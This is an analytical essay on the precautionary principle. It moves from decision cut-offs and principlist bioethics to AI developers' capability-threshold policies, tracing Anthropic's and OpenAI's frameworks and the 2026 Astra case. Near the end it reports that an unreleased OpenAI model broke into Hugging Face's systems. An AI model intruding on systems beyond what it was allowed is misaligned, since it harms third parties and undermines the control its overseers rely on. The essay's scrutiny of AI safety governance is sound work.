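An arbitrary cut-off matters more if the range it was chosen from is also arbitrary. Suppose officials settle on a range of 1% to 10% because they consulted only manufacturers, while many parents think a missed harm is 9,999 times as bad as a needless ban. The parents' cut-off would be 0.01%. By their valuation, permitting a product just under the 5% line, rather than banning it, has a net expected loss of about 500 times the cost of a needless ban. If a missed harm were 99 times as bad, the most precautionary value the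 officials accepted, the net loss would be only four times that cost. Publishing an exact cut-off doesn't address the parents' objection to how officials valued the harm.

A dispute over beef shows how far apart such valuations can be. In 1989 the European Economic Community, which later became part of the European Union, began banning imports of beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones. Ellis and FitzGerald say that the Union gave the benefit of the doubt to consumers, whereas the United States gave it to producers. The Union wanted a "zero level of tolerance". It produced reports that the hormones might cause cancer, but no research on the residues in the meat people eat. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the Union had not carried out a proper risk assessment.

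Ellis and FitzGerald think Europeans were more averse to this risk than North Americans, and that no decision procedure can always reconcile such differences. They conclude that negotiators must work out thresholds within particular agreements rather than globally. Europe and North America could then each choose a cut-off that its own citizens could defend, but a trade tribunal would still not know which one should govern a shipment of beef between them. The European Union kept its ban and accepted the trade penalties.

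## If precaution is weighed against other moral principles, is there one right verdict?

Officials can weigh precaution against other moral considerations, such as a product's benefits or fairness to the company that makes it, rather than treat it as a rule with a cut-off. Peterson, who once called the precautionary principle normatively empty, later defended a view of this kind with Per Sandin.

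Sandin and Peterson argue that no core idea unites all versions of the precautionary principle. The versions have only a family resemblance, so one may share a lot with a second, and the second with a third, while the first and third share little. They also argue that it sometimes makes sense to think of precaution as a non-rigid principle, which people must balance against other principles before reaching a moral verdict. They take this model from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

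The non-rigid reading answers some standard objections, including Sunstein's charge of paralysis. A strict rule against endangering children may forbid a regulator from either approving or refusing the flame retardant. A non-rigid principle only gives the regulator a reason against each option, which is unpleasant but not contradictory. The reading also answers the charge of absolutism, one of the five charges that Sandin and colleagues discussed, because it lets large enough benefits outweigh a threat.

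Peterson's and Stewart's theorems don't apply when precaution is weighed against other moral principles either, because someone who treats a higher risk of catastrophe as one reason among several can still accept that risk to end a famine.

The drawback of weighing precaution against other moral principles is that the precautionary principle no longer decides anything by itself. The regulator must also choose which version of it to weigh, because the versions share no common core. Two officials may both promise to give precaution due weight, while one counts every possible harm to health and the other counts only irreversible harms.

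Some versions of the principle include the weighing. *The precautionary principle and medical decision making* (2004) defends one for doctors and patients, under which people should take reasonable measures to avoid serious and plausible threats. Whether a measure is reasonable depends partly on how its benefits compare with its harms. A doctor who uses this version still has to judge what matters more.

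### Duties that can lose

The idea that a principle can bind people but still be outweighed by another comes largely from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. As Furlan (2024) describes in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Ross thought that people have several basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs they have done, respond to what others have done for them, be just, help others, improve themselves and avoid causing harm. None of these duties derives from the others, and none is absolute.

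Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend and, on the way, passes a road accident in which a driver has been injured. If the promise created their only duty, they should keep it. But they also have a duty to help the driver, which is stronger here, so the right thing to do is stop. The promise still matters, which is why they owe the friend an apology.

Ross called such duties prima facie, meaning "at first sight". The philosopher Brad Hooker prefers "pro tanto", or "as far as this goes", because a duty that is outweighed is still real. If precaution is a duty of this kind, a regulator who approves the retardant for good reasons still has a reason to worry about the rat study, and perhaps to require a label or more tests.

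Ross's theory needs a way to tell which duty is stronger. One option is to rank the duties in advance, but writers have chosen different rankings. According to Furlan, Tristram Engelhardt puts respect for autonomy above helping people. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and K. Danner Clouser put avoiding harm above their other principles, while Robert Veatch puts principles that don't depend on consequences above those that do. People who follow a strict ranking must satisfy the higher principle completely before they consider the lower one. This would settle many conflicts, but the smallest gain on the higher principle would then outweigh any loss on the lower one, as with the lexical rules for catastrophe.

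The other option is balancing, which means judging which principle carries more weight in the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress use it for their four principles:

- respect for autonomy, or people's capacity to make their own decisions
- nonmaleficence, or not causing harm
- beneficence, or providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs
- justice, or distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

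The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* states that the four principles have no fixed order of priority. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), calls each a firm obligation that people may set aside only when another obligation overrides it.

Precaution isn't fully separate from these four principles. Keeping a harmful chemical away from children, for example, already serves nonmaleficence, so an official who adds precaution as a fifth principle may count the same threat twice.

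### How much does precaution weigh?

Ross and Beauchamp don't use numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose a regulator scores two options for the flame retardant from 0 to 10. Approval scores 8 on benefit and 2 on precaution. Restriction scores 3 on benefit and 7 on precaution. Precaution has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and benefit has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The totals are:

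approval = 8(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 8 − 6*w*

restriction = 3(1 − *w*) + 7*w* = 3 + 4*w*

They are equal when *w* is 0.5.

| Weight on precaution | Approval | Restriction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.3 | 4.8 | approve |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | tie |
| 0.55 | 4.7 | 5.2 | restrict |

Two regulators who agree about every fact and every score can therefore reach opposite verdicts because one cares slightly more about precaution.

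Many decisions depend less on the exact weight given to precaution. If approval scored 6 on precaution instead of 2, it would win at any precaution weight below about 0.83, so regulators with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 would both approve. Balancing can give a determinate decision without an exact weight, as long as every reasonable weight leads to the same option.

An instruction to give precaution a weight of 0.55 also doesn't determine a verdict until officials have said what a point on each scale stands for. Suppose another regulator measures precaution on a scale that extends to much worse disasters, so that approval scores 1 and restriction 3.5. The verdict then changes at a weight of about 0.67, so a regulator who kept the weight at 0.55 would approve the retardant instead of restricting it.

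It is better for officials to give reasons for the weight they put on precaution than to rely on intuition. Henry Richardson, a philosopher who criticises balancing, complains that relying on intuition makes the result arbitrary. DeMarco and Ford (2006), in *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, call the reasoned approach deliberative balancing. In their example, parents refuse treatment for their child on religious grounds, though the child will surely die without it and it carries little risk or burden. People can argue that the parents' wishes matter less here because the harm is so serious and the burden so small. Similar reasons could show that a weight of 0.05 on precaution is far too low for a chemical that may permanently injure children, but it is hard to think of a reason that favours 0.55 over 0.45.

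Settled judgements about other cases can narrow the range. Beauchamp recommends a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people start from the moral judgements they are most confident about and adjust their principles and judgements until they fit together. Suppose everyone is confident that the regulator was right to approve a fire-resistant paint, and right to restrict a solvent:

| | Approval: benefit, precaution | Restriction: benefit, precaution | What the judgement implies |
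|---|---|---|---|
| Paint (approved) | 9, 3 | 2, 6 | *w* is below 0.7 |
| Solvent (restricted) | 6, 1 | 4, 7 | *w* is above 0.25 |

The weight must then be between 0.25 and 0.7, which still allows either verdict on the retardant. Another case could settle the matter only if its verdict changed at a weight close to 0.5. But such a case would be about as finely balanced as the retardant, so people would probably not feel confident about its verdict.

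Beauchamp also allows people to resolve conflicts by appealing to another principle, a procedure or an authority. If the agency head announced a weight of 0.6 and published the scales, every office would restrict the retardant. That would make the decision determinate without showing that 0.6 was the right weight.

Beauchamp says that two morally acceptable options may each have good but not decisive reasons behind them, so his view allows more than one acceptable choice if nothing narrows the range further. In *Risk and mid-level moral principles*, Espinoza and Peterson (2012) distinguish how strong an obligation is from the degree to which it is valid, and argue that when principles like these conflict, some acts may be neither permissible nor impermissible. They apply the idea to vaccines for pandemic influenza.

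If both options are acceptable, the regulator can choose either and defend the choice as permissible. If approval is instead neither permissible nor impermissible, the regulator can't defend it as permissible, and a critic can't call it wrong. On either view, the options may be incommensurable rather than equally good.

### Is principlism only a checklist?

Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" in 1990 as a criticism. Annoni (2026) reassesses the resulting dispute in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*. Clouser and Gert argued that a principle such as John Stuart Mill's principle of utility summarises a whole theory, which people can consult when they are unsure what the principle implies. In their view, the four principles of biomedical ethics have no such theory behind them. Doctors can use them like chapter headings, as reminders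 to think about autonomy or justice, but can't derive a conclusion from them.

Clouser and Gert argued that doctors don't need to be reminded of the principles in easy cases, and that in hard cases the principles conflict and doctors have no impartial way to choose between them. They also complained of an "anthology syndrome", in which doctors learn fragments of several incompatible moral theories and pick whichever suits the case.

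Adding precaution to the list would not answer this criticism, because it would give the regulator one more principle to weigh and several more possible conflicts between principles.

Gert, Clouser and Culver's own system rests on moral rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". To judge an exception, people first describe the case using only morally relevant features that everyone could understand. They then ask what would happen if everybody knew such conduct was allowed. The conduct is strongly justified if all moral agents would favour allowing it, unjustified if none would, and controversial if they would disagree.

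This procedure is more definite than "balance the principles", but it doesn't guarantee a single verdict. Suppose everyone knew that regulators could approve a useful chemical despite one worrying study in rats. Some impartial people would accept this for the sake of fire safety and others would not, so approval would probably count as controversial. The regulator would then be in roughly the same position as in Beauchamp's account, with two acceptable options.

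Beauchamp replies similarly. He agrees that the general principles need more content, but says that no set of principles or rules could anticipate every conflict or solve moral problems mechanically. The ethicist Andrew Lustig also defends using several principles without a single theory to unite them. He points to conditions that Beauchamp and Childress adapted from just war theory to resolve conflicts between principles. Roughly, people may override a principle only if they have a realistic chance of achieving their aim and no morally better alternative, and they must infringe the principle as little as possible.

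These conditions limit how people may override a principle more than they settle which principle should take priority. If a licence limited to aircraft seats would protect children as well as a complete refusal, the regulator should grant it, because it restricts the manufacturer less. But the conditions don't settle whether protecting children from an uncertain harm justifies the loss of fire safety at home.

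Annoni thinks both sides are partly right. Beauchamp and Childress can explain how their principles get their content from people's intuitions, shared norms, laws and the gradual adjustment of all these to one another. In his view, they don't explain why that content has any authority. He is most concerned that they give no account of impartiality. A doctor deciding whether to withhold information from a patient is both advocate and judge in the same case, and may sincerely mistake a convenient balance for a fair one.

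He thinks Beauchamp and Childress could escape only by adopting a substantive account of impartiality or by relying on agreement alone. The first would require the kind of moral theory they avoid, and the second would make even the four principles optional. But he also thinks Gert and his colleagues can't derive all of medical ethics from the morality everyone shares, because their role gives doctors special duties.

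An account of impartiality would exclude biased weights, such as a low weight on precaution chosen by an official who hopes for a job with the manufacturer. But two people with nothing to gain could still choose weights of 0.45 and 0.55. The duties of a role may narrow the range further. For example, officials at a children's health agency have a reason to give precaution against toxic chemicals more weight than a fire service would. Each body might then reach a definite verdict on the retardant, though perhaps not the same one.

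### Rewriting the principles instead of weighing them

Richardson thinks people can often resolve a conflict between principles by specification, which means adding content to a general principle until it fits the case. The additions may state what people should do, when, where, how or to whom. They must be relevant to the original principle, and anything that satisfies the new principle must also satisfy the original.

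For example, "respect people's autonomy" might become a norm that doctors should honour a patient's autonomy by following the advance directive the patient wrote while still competent. An advance directive is a document in which patients state what treatment they would want. Richardson objected to a shorter version, "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant." As DeMarco and Ford explain, a patient might change their mind without updating the document, so following it would not always respect the patient's autonomy.

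Richardson hopes that when principles conflict, more specific versions of them will be compatible. He says that once people have specified their norms well enough, simple inspection will often show what to do. The regulator could specify precaution as "keep out of homes any chemical that permanently slows learning in young animals at doses like those children receive". The rats in the flame retardant study swallowed large doses, so this norm gives no reason to restrict the chemical, and the regulator can approve it without weighing anything.

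But the regulator could just as well have written "at any dose", and the norm would then keep the retardant out of homes. Both versions add relevant detail to the same principle. Steel's adjustable principle leaves a similar choice, and the regulator needs some reason to prefer one version.

Beauchamp gives an example from medicine. A doctor who also does research has a duty to act in the interests of present patients and a duty to produce knowledge for future ones. One specification of these duties forbids doctors to use their own patients in research. Another allows it if they tell the patients about both roles and any conflict of interest. Both specifications give clear answers, but only the second lets doctors recruit their own patients.

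Richardson objects that balancing hides people's real reasons and gives them an excuse for laziness. DeMarco and Ford think that specification hides more. They point out that Richardson himself uses balancing when he works out whether parents may use disposable nappies despite the environmental damage. The considerations that were outweighed may no longer be visible in the finished norm.

DeMarco and Ford's main example is a severely malformed newborn whose parents want doctors to stop giving food and water. Richardson specifies the norm against killing so that it protects a child who could become self-conscious, unless the child would be better off dead. DeMarco and Ford reply that deciding this requires weighing different aspects of the child's life. Richardson also specifies the norm about parents so that doctors should respect their reasonable choices as long as these respect the child's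 rights. But it is often unclear what rights a newborn has, and whether they include a right to surgery.

Carson Strong, a critic of specification, prefers casuistry, which compares a hard case with settled ones. His hard case is a newborn with trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, whose oesophagus doesn't reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and would have severe mental disabilities if she did. Strong compares her with two other babies. The first has the same problem with the oesophagus but is likely to survive with fairly mild disabilities, and doctors should treat that baby. The second was born without most of the brain, and the parents may refuse treatment. Strong concludes that the newborn with trisomy 18 is closer to the second baby, so her parents may refuse too. DeMarco and Ford answer that this comparison depends on the prospects of survival and awareness,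 and that Strong is balancing them.

DeMarco and Ford seem right that somebody has to weigh the considerations at some point. Richardson accepts weighing within a single principle. He would presumably let the regulator compare lost learning with deaths from fire, since precaution applies to both, but object to comparing precaution with a company's freedom to trade. DeMarco and Ford see no important difference, because even the harms and benefits of one operation may include death, changes in behaviour and financial cost, which have no common scale. The regulator's precaution score of 2 for approval, for example, had already combined two very different dangers.

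When the weighing happens still matters. Kaplow's case for rules also applies to specified norms, since officials who face many similar products save work by weighing once in advance. DeMarco and Ford have good reason to distrust fixed rules, because they are thinking mainly of doctors treating individual patients, who need to notice when a case is unusual.

*Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2011, defends specification more firmly than Beauchamp and Childress do. It argues that Strong's casuistry works in much the same way, and that applied ethics needs specification or a similar method to identify morally relevant facts. This is plausible. A regulator who knows only that precaution matters can't tell which facts are relevant, such as the dose or the species. But two regulators who agree that the dose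 matters may still disagree about how much weight to give it.

### Can any finite rule capture morality?

Furlan doubts that specification can succeed completely. Someone has to decide which of the conflicting principles to change, and this seems to require judging beforehand which has priority. People can also specify a principle in many ways, so they need a method for comparing the results. He also sees a tension in Richardson's account, since a specified norm is supposed to both preserve and change the content of the original.

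His deeper objection is the uncodifiability thesis, that no finite set of rules can fully state how moral properties depend on non-moral facts. Kind acts, for example, may have nothing in common that a person could describe without already understanding kindness. The same fact can also count for an act in one setting and against it in another. Irreversibility usually counts against a policy, but it makes the eradication of smallpox better.

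Furlan argues that there may be infinitely many combinations of non-moral facts, so no finite principle could take account of them all. This step is weak because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "a whole number is even if it is divisible by two" does. Furlan needs the stronger claim that moral cases follow no finite pattern, which their number doesn't establish. His examples still give some reason to expect exceptions to any norm a regulator writes.

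Hard cases could still have right answers even if the uncodifiability thesis is true. The philosopher John McDowell, whom Furlan quotes, thinks that applying any moral code mechanically would sometimes strike a person as wrong. That person might be seeing the right answer in a case where the code gives the wrong one.

The question whether there is "one right verdict" therefore combines three claims: that a right answer exists, that balancing or specification will find it, and that people who use the principles will agree on it. Espinoza and Peterson deny that a right answer always exists. DeMarco and Ford do not promise that balancing will find it, and recommend balancing mainly because it makes people's reasons clear to those who disagree. People can agree even without a right answer, for example when every office uses the weight the agency head announced.

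Hardman and Hutchinson argue in *Rules, practices and principles* that general principles can't guide action on their own and get that power from the practices in which people use them. This is one explanation of how people come to agree. Toxicologists, for example, can agree on a limit without a shared theory of how much caution is right, because they share the practice of dividing by 100.

### Do people who use the principles agree?

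According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, Beauchamp believes that researchers can test the effectiveness of the four principles, though he offers no systematic data of his own. The available studies mostly test whether people's judgements agree and whether their stated principles predict those judgements. They provide little direct evidence about whether a right answer exists.

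Page (2012), in *The four principles*, asked 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland to compare six principles, Beauchamp and Childress's four plus truth-telling and confidentiality. For each of the 15 pairs, the students chose the more important principle and rated how much more important it was. Page used the answers to calculate weights for each student, adding up to 1.

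Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25. Truth-telling had the lowest, 0.12, and the other four had 0.15 or 0.16. But individual students' weights differed widely. One student gave nonmaleficence a weight of 0.48 and confidentiality 0.02, while another gave them 0.07 and 0.47.

Many students were also inconsistent. A student might rate autonomy above justice, justice above truth-telling, and truth-telling above autonomy. The average inconsistency score was 0.32, where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means random answers. The usual recommended limit is 0.10. When Page removed the most inconsistent students, the average weights stayed the same.

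The students also judged four medical scenarios, about fertility treatment, a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses, a doctor's confidentiality and a patient's wish to die. Page found no significant correlation between the weights and the judgements, with correlations ranging from −0.17 to 0.12. A student who gave autonomy a high weight in the abstract was therefore not noticeably more likely to approve of helping the patient die.

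A sample of 94 could miss a weak connection, and the participants were first-year psychology students, not doctors. Page also mentions that the weights varied too little to predict much. Still, the result counts against the idea that people use a fixed value of *w* from case to case. It fits Ross's view better, since he expected people to judge a duty's strength in the circumstances of each case. An earlier study of Israeli social workers, by Ruth Landau and Rujla Osmo, suggests the same. Page reports that 45% of the social workers ranked the protection of life first, but that the group otherwise agreed little and changed the importance of their principles according to the case.

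For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 practising American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that served different principles among the four. In one, the choice was between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects them from harm, and discharging them, which respects their autonomy.

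In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won the support of more than 70% of the physicians. Overall agreement was 0.244, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is low, but the researchers had built the cases to be hard. They excluded any in which one option was at least as good on every principle, and reviewers rejected 60 of 110 candidates. Even so, more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option in the other 26 cases.

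The physicians disagreed about how the principles applied as well as how much weight to give them. When they labelled each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each principle, pairs of them gave the same label 59% of the time. Most differences were over whether a principle was involved at all, and few were over whether an option promoted or violated it. In the flame retardant example, this would be like disagreeing about the scores before choosing the weights.

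Neither study directly tests principlism as a method. Page's students judged the scenarios before they compared the principles, and Chandak and colleagues didn't show their physicians the labels or ask them to balance anything. A better test would train one group of doctors in balancing and another in specification, then see whether the doctors within either group agreed with each other more than doctors with neither kind of training did.

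Chandak and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to 12 AI language models, asking each model about each case ten times. The models' repeated answers varied much less than the answers of different physicians. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, including many that divided the physicians. The researchers then used the choices to estimate weights, much as the settled cases about paint and solvent put limits on *w*. Autonomy had a weight of about 44% for the physicians as a group, but 6% to 13% for four of the models.

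These estimates are rough. Only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle when the researchers replaced the original labels with the physicians' new ones. The models' consistency doesn't depend on the labels, but it doesn't show that their answers are right. A patient who asks one model about a hard choice will probably get the same advice every time, while another model may recommend the opposite just as consistently.

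## Do capability thresholds give AI developers a determinate rule for withholding a model?

Several AI companies have written precautionary rules for their own products. Each rule sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that a future model might reach, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must not release it until certain safeguards are in place.

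Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, calls such promises "conditional, or if-then, commitments". It published the first policy built on them, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

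These commitments are precautionary because companies make them before anyone has suffered the harm. The harm condition can be fairly exact. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

An if-then commitment has the form of a rule, but it determines whether to withhold a particular model only if the consequence is definite and the company can tell whether the model meets the condition.

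### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

A developer could tie its safeguards to the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure than the model's ability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations is over the threshold and one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ is under it, regardless of what either can do. The threshold is very determinate, but it is not a very accurate measure of ability because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation.

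A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. It might allow at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a model causes more than 1,000 deaths. Such a limit is much closer to what people care about than a capability threshold is, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply than compute thresholds, because testing what a model knows about virology is harder than counting the operations used to train it, but the results are a better guide to how dangerous the model is. Koessler and colleagues suggested in 2024 that companies could use risk thresholds directly, to decide whether to release a model, or indirectly, to decide where to set capability thresholds. The indirect use resembles Wade's method for marine mammals, which started from an acceptable chance of failure and worked back to a recovery factor. But Wade could simulate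 whale populations over 100 years, and AI developers have no comparable simulation.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about all three types. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 people, mostly from an expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

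| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold, the company should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| It is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which abilities | 1.13 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards, it should pause | 0.83 |
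| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |

The experts liked thresholds better as a reason to do more work than as a reason to stop. An average of zero could mean that most were neutral or that their disagreements cancelled out, but either way there was no consensus for a strict rule. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor methods for estimating risk. The experts were more willing to support a pause when a model crosses a "red line", meaning an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and this proposal scored 1.27.

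The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good tool, so it probably overstates support for them. The experts' firm rejection of letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and their concern about conflicts of interest (1.54) are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI each write their own thresholds, which are voluntary.

### What the wording has to settle

Suppose a company's rule is "If a model can significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon, don't release it without strong safeguards." The most obvious difficulty is that "significantly" is vague. Companies have tried to make such descriptions more exact. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the amateur as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. This removes some borderline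 cases, but it is still unclear whether raising such a person's chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as significant help.

Other descriptions are much looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of "loss of control" of an AI system, although developers are already expected to deal with the threat under California law and a European code of practice.

The company also needs a test. It can't ask amateurs to make real weapons, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but its final decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same scores. If the results are unclear, someone has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous or safe until tests show otherwise.

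"Strong safeguards" can be as vague as "significantly help". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the company's standard for its lower tier of thresholds "super vague" and says nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

A company may also have allowed itself exceptions. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but the word "meaningfully" leaves OpenAI some discretion.

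An AI developer can also revise its own thresholds, which may be holding up its own product. Congress can revise the limit for marine mammals too, but it doesn't own the fishing boats that the limit affects.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that crossed certain thresholds needed the level 3 safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using it to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it couldn't yet tell what more powerful models would require.

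Some of the early requirements were so exact that even a trivial lapse was easy to see. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and it admits in its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that one round of tests in the first year was three days late. The company thought the extra days had produced better tests, and it changed the interval to six months.

It was much harder to tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards for some of its models. It later explained that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it took "a precautionary approach" and applied the safeguards anyway. Also in May 2025, it narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

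When Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, it conceded that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that a model would help someone make a weapon, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study is finished.

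Most of this ambiguity came from missing facts rather than vague wording. Even if Anthropic had defined "significantly help" as doubling an amateur's chance of success, it wouldn't have known whether its models did that.

The new policy also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. It now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic won't promise to follow these recommendations unless other developers do too. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful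 companies would set the pace.

Later versions made some of the thresholds more exact. The clearest example is the threshold for automating AI research:

| Version | A model crosses the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | do all the work of an entry-level researcher (lower level), or dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems (higher level) |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
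| 3.4 (July 2026) | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause |

Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either that AI abilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic specified the first meaning, and the July version includes a worked example. Suppose developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and also make their methods 3 times as efficient, a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving an increase of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

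Anthropic made this condition more precise but weakened the consequence. Under the old policy, if a model crossed the lower research threshold, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Under the new one, Anthropic plans security projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and published risk reports, none of which requires it to withhold the model.

The tests have also become less definite. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to ask for a convincing argument and admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

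### Was the old commitment worth keeping?

Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, were at first mostly critical of Anthropic's rewritten policy. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that says in a published report that the risk is too high, and releases the model anyway, will probably attract less criticism than the large amount it would have faced for breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress, and Williams and Freund would have liked firmer promises, such as requiring the board's approval before the company releases very capable models.

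Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its new reports also cover some models that only its employees use. The old commitment had never been unconditional. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the next version extended this to any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think being honest about this is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

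That is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also suggests that the old rule was less determinate than many people had assumed. The company had promised to stop unless it judged that its competitors' behaviour justified carrying on, but readers who overlooked the footnote with that exception thought the promise was unconditional.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the change also applies to other companies. If crossing a threshold leads to very expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed it. When test results are ambiguous, researchers don't have to lie to avoid declaring it, because they can ask for another study. Stricter consequences can therefore make a company's findings less reliable, at least while it judges its own models.

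### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's framework has two tiers of threshold, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This sounds like a determinate rule, and OpenAI had to apply it in August 2026.

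On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model reaches this threshold if it can break into many well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements, but other work on the model continued.

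Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, which is partly right. The framework calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach a Critical threshold. But it requires a halt only once a model reaches that threshold, and OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had.

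OpenAI also had a reason other than the threshold for slowing down. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited both this incident and Astra. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to a later announcement, the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the action that looked most like a halt was mainly a response to an accident.

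OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI had restarted a large training run four days earlier. OpenAI planned to make Astra available soon, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. More people working on cyber defence would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and everyone else would get a more restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed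 out that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

| | What the 2025 framework fixed | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Description | breaking into "many hardened" systems without human help | how many is "many", and what counts as "hardened" |
| Test | automated tests, with indicative scores set in advance | how to weigh the scores against other evidence |
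| Unclear results | extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the threshold | how confident the forecast must be, and which safeguards |
| Response | no further development until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards | what those safeguards must achieve |
| Exceptions | weaker safeguards if a rival has none that are comparable | whether this "meaningfully" increases the overall risk |
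| Revision | OpenAI expected to update the text first | when, and what the new text would require |

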